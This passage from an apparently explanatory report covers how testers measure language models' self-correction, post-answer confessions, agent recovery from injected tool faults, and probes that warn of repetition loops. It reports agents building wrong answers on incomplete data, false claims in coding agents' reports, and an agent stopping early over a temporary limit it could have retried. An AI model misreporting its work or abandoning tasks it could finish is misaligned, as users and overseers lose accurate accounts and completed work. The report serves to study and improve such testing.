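Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In four common training sets, the typical response contained no words like "Wait" or "However", which can introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning sets, its blind spot fell by 76.0%.

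The share of its own mistakes that the model repaired rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics, but the share of users' mistakes it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also reduces the blind spot, so testers should report both shares as well as the ratio.

Tsui also found that the internal activations of two of the models differed consistently depending on whether a mistake was attributed to the user or to the model itself. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the pattern for users' mistakes raised its repair rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it probably works in some other way.

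The two conditions differ in where the model starts writing, as well as in whose mistake it appears to be. The model begins a new turn after a mistake in the user's message, but continues an existing turn after a mistake in its own answer. After a complete sentence such as "The answer is 3", a model may just end its turn. This could explain why Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off, repaired only 0.4% of the trivial mistakes but 25.4% of those in harder mathematics. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the turn.

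### Natural mistakes are harder to catch

Tsui also tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on mistakes from their own finished answers. When Tsui presented these as a user's mistakes, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 9.9% on one collection of mathematics problems and 12.4% after Tsui removed the two hardest sources. The same model corrected 65.2% of the mistakes that GPT-4.1 had written into school mathematics solutions. The comparison isn't clean because the problems differ, and a model's natural mistakes also tend to occur where it is weak. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% range as a minimum for the share of mistakes that the models knew enough to catch. Tsui also warns that the 64.5% blind spot doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

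Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared inserted and natural mistakes more directly. They trained three very small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted mistakes, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

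The team designed the inserted mistakes to resemble natural ones. To check this on multiplication, they took 100 faulty solutions from each model and generated 10,000 inserted mistakes for the step that had gone wrong. For 95.3% to 99.0% of the solutions, at least one inserted mistake matched the natural one exactly.

They then cut off solutions just after the first mistake and had the trained models continue them. The natural mistakes came from versions of the same models that had trained only on correct solutions.

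| Model and task | Inserted mistakes recognised | Natural mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The largest drop is on Sudoku, but the team measured the match between inserted and natural mistakes only on multiplication. A poor match could therefore explain part of the Sudoku result. The Gemma result is better evidence because the inserted mistakes covered 99.0% of that model's natural mistakes on the same task.

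Recognising a mistake also didn't guarantee a repair. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong step again.

### What this means for tests with inserted mistakes

Testers can insert a mistake at any step, including one the model would almost always get right. The model's own mistakes occur mostly on steps that are hard for it, where redoing the work may produce the same wrong result.

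In an invented example, a task has 90 easy steps, which a model gets right 99% of the time, and 10 hard steps, which it gets right 50% of the time. It notices 95% of mistakes on easy steps and 10% on hard ones. If testers insert mistakes at random steps, 90% land on easy steps, and the model notices

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865,

or 86.5%. Left alone, it makes an average of 0.9 mistakes on easy steps and 5 on hard ones, and notices

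(0.9 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.10) / 5.9 = 0.23,

or 23%. Nothing about the model has changed between the two figures, only the location of the mistakes.

Inserted mistakes are still useful for finding out why a model fails, because testers can keep the mistake the same and change who seems to have made it. But the repair rate for inserted mistakes is a poor estimate of what users would see, so testers need mistakes the model makes on its own to estimate that.

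Testers can ask the model each question ten times and pick the questions it gets right in some runs and wrong in others. The right runs suggest that the model is able to avoid the mistakes in the wrong ones. Testers can then cut a wrong run off just after its first mistake and let the model continue several times, which shows how often it repairs a mistake it made itself. This method leaves out mistakes that the model makes in every run, so testers should put those in a separate group and not assume that the same repair rate applies.

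### Asking for a report after the answer

Testers can also ask the model to report on its answer instead of revising it. For example, they can ask, "List any instruction you did not follow, any guess you made and any claim you cannot support." People sometimes call such reports confessions. They can be useful even if the model can't repair the mistake, because the user then knows what to check.

Scoring works as it does for warnings. Suppose a model gets 80 of 200 answers wrong and correctly reports the mistake in 36 of them. It also reports a nonexistent mistake in 12 of the 120 right answers. It has reported 45% of its failures and raised a false alarm on 10% of its right answers, and 36 of its 48 reports (75%) are correct.

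The false alarms matter because asking a model to find problems can lead it to report ones that don't exist, as in the reviews of logic programs by Vaccarino and colleagues. A report of no problems is also weak evidence that the work is sound, since Yang and colleagues found false claims in coding agents' reports.

Testers should score the model's report of its mistakes against the answer key or a record of the model's actions. They should also run the same items without asking for a report, to see which problems the model mentions unprompted.

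### Recovering from faulty tools

An agent that uses tools can go wrong because of a fault outside the model, such as a search that times out or a database that returns half of its rows. Testers can cause these faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, to see how the agent reacts. The model makes a mistake if it accepts the bad data and builds an answer on it, even though the original fault was outside the model.

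*When Tools Fail* (2026) sorts faults in two ways. An explicit fault produces an error message, while an implicit one produces data that looks normal but is wrong. A temporary fault disappears if the agent tries again, while a permanent one requires it to find another approach or stop. A good test includes all four combinations, because retrying is the right response to a timeout but won't help if the agent lacks permission to open a file.

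Kaynar and colleagues built a test with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave four agents 30 tasks and planned a fault, from one of nine types, in 2,100 runs. They then compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones.

| Agent | Correct | Made-up or wrong result | No result claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
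| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

The last column includes both flagged failures and runs that ended without an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave a wrong result more than three times as often.

The type of fault had a larger effect than the choice of agent. When a tool returned incomplete data, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong result. In one of them, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the correct total was $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a wrong result, and in 78.1% the agent claimed no result.

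The true effect of incomplete data is probably larger than measured, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. This happened, for example, when the tool had returned only a single row. Red teams should record both whether each fault occurred and whether it altered the data.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separately scored whether models noticed a fault, changed their plan and recovered. Six models attempted 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, with at most one fault per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked correctly, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values.

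Recovery rates also need a baseline. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the files, bookings and other records in the same state as a run by the same model without a fault. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. When the fault was a plausible wrong value, 60.4% of runs matched, so it seemed to do almost no harm. That is partly because the measure ignored what the model told the user, so a model could leave every record intact and still report the wrong fuel level. Only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

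The two studies reached seemingly conflicting results about reasoning, but both could be right because they made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning and found that the same agents' wrong results rose by 8.3 points. Kraishan compared separately trained models and found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their plan more often but recovered at about the same rate. Kraishan also counted only problems that a model put into words, and a reasoning model may react to a fault without mentioning it.

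### Whether reminders and advice help

In another test with one pair of Claude models, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The instruction made no clear difference. The models noticed 60.6% of plausible wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. Kraishan notes that earlier work found a benefit from a short warning, but the models in that work were judging a single output, not carrying out a longer plan.

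More specific advice can make things worse. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on creating a report and an issue (a record of a problem) in GitLab, a platform for software projects. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of the unfinished steps with advice or a neutral message that it could take one more turn. Each condition had 216 runs per model.

GPT-4o mini succeeded in 124 runs with the advice and 142 with the neutral message. The advice turned 20 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes. In all 20 new failures, the agent hit a temporary limit on how often it could make requests. It honestly reported that it couldn't finish, but it could have tried again. The advice ended with an instruction to report any blocked step, which may have encouraged the agent to stop, although Gupta couldn't isolate the cause.

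For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, the differences were close to zero and inconclusive. On six related tasks, a revised version of the advice led to 161 correct results in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for the neutral message. But the revised advice also gave some agents information they hadn't had before, so its wording may not explain all of the improvement.

The neutral message is a useful control because an extra turn can itself lead to a repair. If a red team compared advice with no message, it would count repairs caused by the extra turn alone as effects of the advice.

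Ordinary software may check answers more dependably than a model does. Kaynar and colleagues replaced most of their monitor's judgements about final answers with code that checks whether the main figures in an answer appear in any tool's output and recalculates totals and averages. With the new monitor, correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and wrong ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor also used a stronger model than any of the agents to supervise each step after an error, so the improvement doesn't measure how well the agents recover on their own. Recalculation would still pass a total added up correctly from an incomplete set of rows.

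### Detecting a failure and warning of it early

Some failures unfold over many tokens, so the timing of an alarm matters. An alarm before the failure starts gives a system time to stop or redirect the model, but a later one can only limit the damage.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three tasks: judging a finished response, detecting a failure once it has begun, and warning before it begins. Suppose a response starts to fail at token 900. A monitor that first raises an alarm at token 760 gives 140 tokens of warning, while one that first raises an alarm at token 1,010 detects the failure 110 tokens late. Both monitors can get the same score on ordinary whole-response AUROC.

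The team tested this on responses that fall into endless repetition, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts and marked where each loop began. They then trained probes on the models' internal activations and set each probe's threshold so that the probe raised an alarm on at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set.

| Result for the basic probe | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
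|---|---|---|---|
| Failing responses with any alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarm before the loop began | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Typical first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

Random alarms would have come before the loop in 25%, 34% and 17% of the failing responses they reached. The Mistral probe therefore detected failures well but was poor at warning of them in advance. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the maximum length had an AUROC above 0.998 for all three models, but its alarm came on the last token, too late to serve as a warning.

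De Negri and colleagues also tested the probes on prompts from two sources not used to train them. The basic probes for Llama and Mistral still raised an alarm on almost every failing response, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop began fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

Repetition is easier to study than factual error because it has a visible starting point and lasts a long time. When a model gives the wrong date for a village chapel in a one-line answer, the error begins at the date, with almost no text before it. A useful warning would therefore have to come before the model starts to answer, like the predictions Yax and colleagues trained their models to make.

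### Repeating the tests on matched pairs

None of these studies compared familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same items. Tsui used familiar mathematics and trivial questions, and Wu and colleagues used multiplication and Sudoku. The agent studies used ordinary office and software tasks, and Gupta's later tasks closely resembled the earlier ones. De Negri and colleagues came closest by using prompts from two sources that were new to the probes, but these may not have been new to the language models.

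A red team can run all four tests on its matched pairs. For the museum question, it would insert the starting time of 10:05 into both the English and Maltese versions. In a made-up result, the model corrects the following shares.

| Version | User's mistake | Own answer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Maltese | 50% | 30% | 0.40 |

In Maltese, the model repairs half as many mistakes in its own answers, but its blind spot is only slightly larger. Most of the drop occurs because the model is less able to fix the mistakes at all. Training it to check itself more often would therefore probably help little in Maltese.

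The ratio becomes unreliable when the model can rarely fix even a user's mistake, as is likely with facts about obscure places. If it corrects 4 of 100 mistakes presented as a user's and 2 of 100 presented as its own, the blind spot is 0.5. Correcting one more of its own would lower that to 0.25, and correcting one fewer would raise it to 0.75. For such questions, testers can put the correct date in a passage that comes with the question. The model can then repair the mistake by noticing the conflict, without having to remember the date.

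The neutral check uses the model's own answers. In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the model got 170 familiar and 120 unfamiliar items right. Suppose a check then has these effects.

| Version | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 12 of 30 (40%) | 5 of 170 (3%) | +7 |
| Unfamiliar | 12 of 80 (15%) | 14 of 120 (12%) | −2 |

The number of repairs is the same, but the check raises accuracy on familiar items and slightly lowers it on unfamiliar ones. As with warnings, testers should also compare repair rates on the pairs where the model got both versions wrong.

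Testers should count withdrawn answers separately from corrected ones. A model with no information about when a chapel was built can't correct a wrong date, but it can withdraw the date and reply "I don't know." This is better than replacing one invented date with another, but withdrawing a correct answer is a false alarm.

For agents, the familiar and unfamiliar versions can contain the same data in different formats, such as an ordinary spreadsheet and an export from an old stock-keeping program. With 40 tasks, two formats and three conditions (no fault, an error message and missing rows), the test takes 240 runs. The fault-free runs are necessary because the unfamiliar format may cause failures by itself. Suppose that without a fault, the agent completes 36 tasks with the spreadsheet and 28 with the export, and that with missing rows, it completes 24 with the spreadsheet and 10 with the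 export. The format alone reduces the number of completed tasks by 8, and the missing rows reduce it by 12 with the spreadsheet and 18 with the export. With only 40 tasks, the difference between 12 and 18 could be due to chance, so the team would need more tasks before concluding that the agent handles the fault worse in the unfamiliar format.
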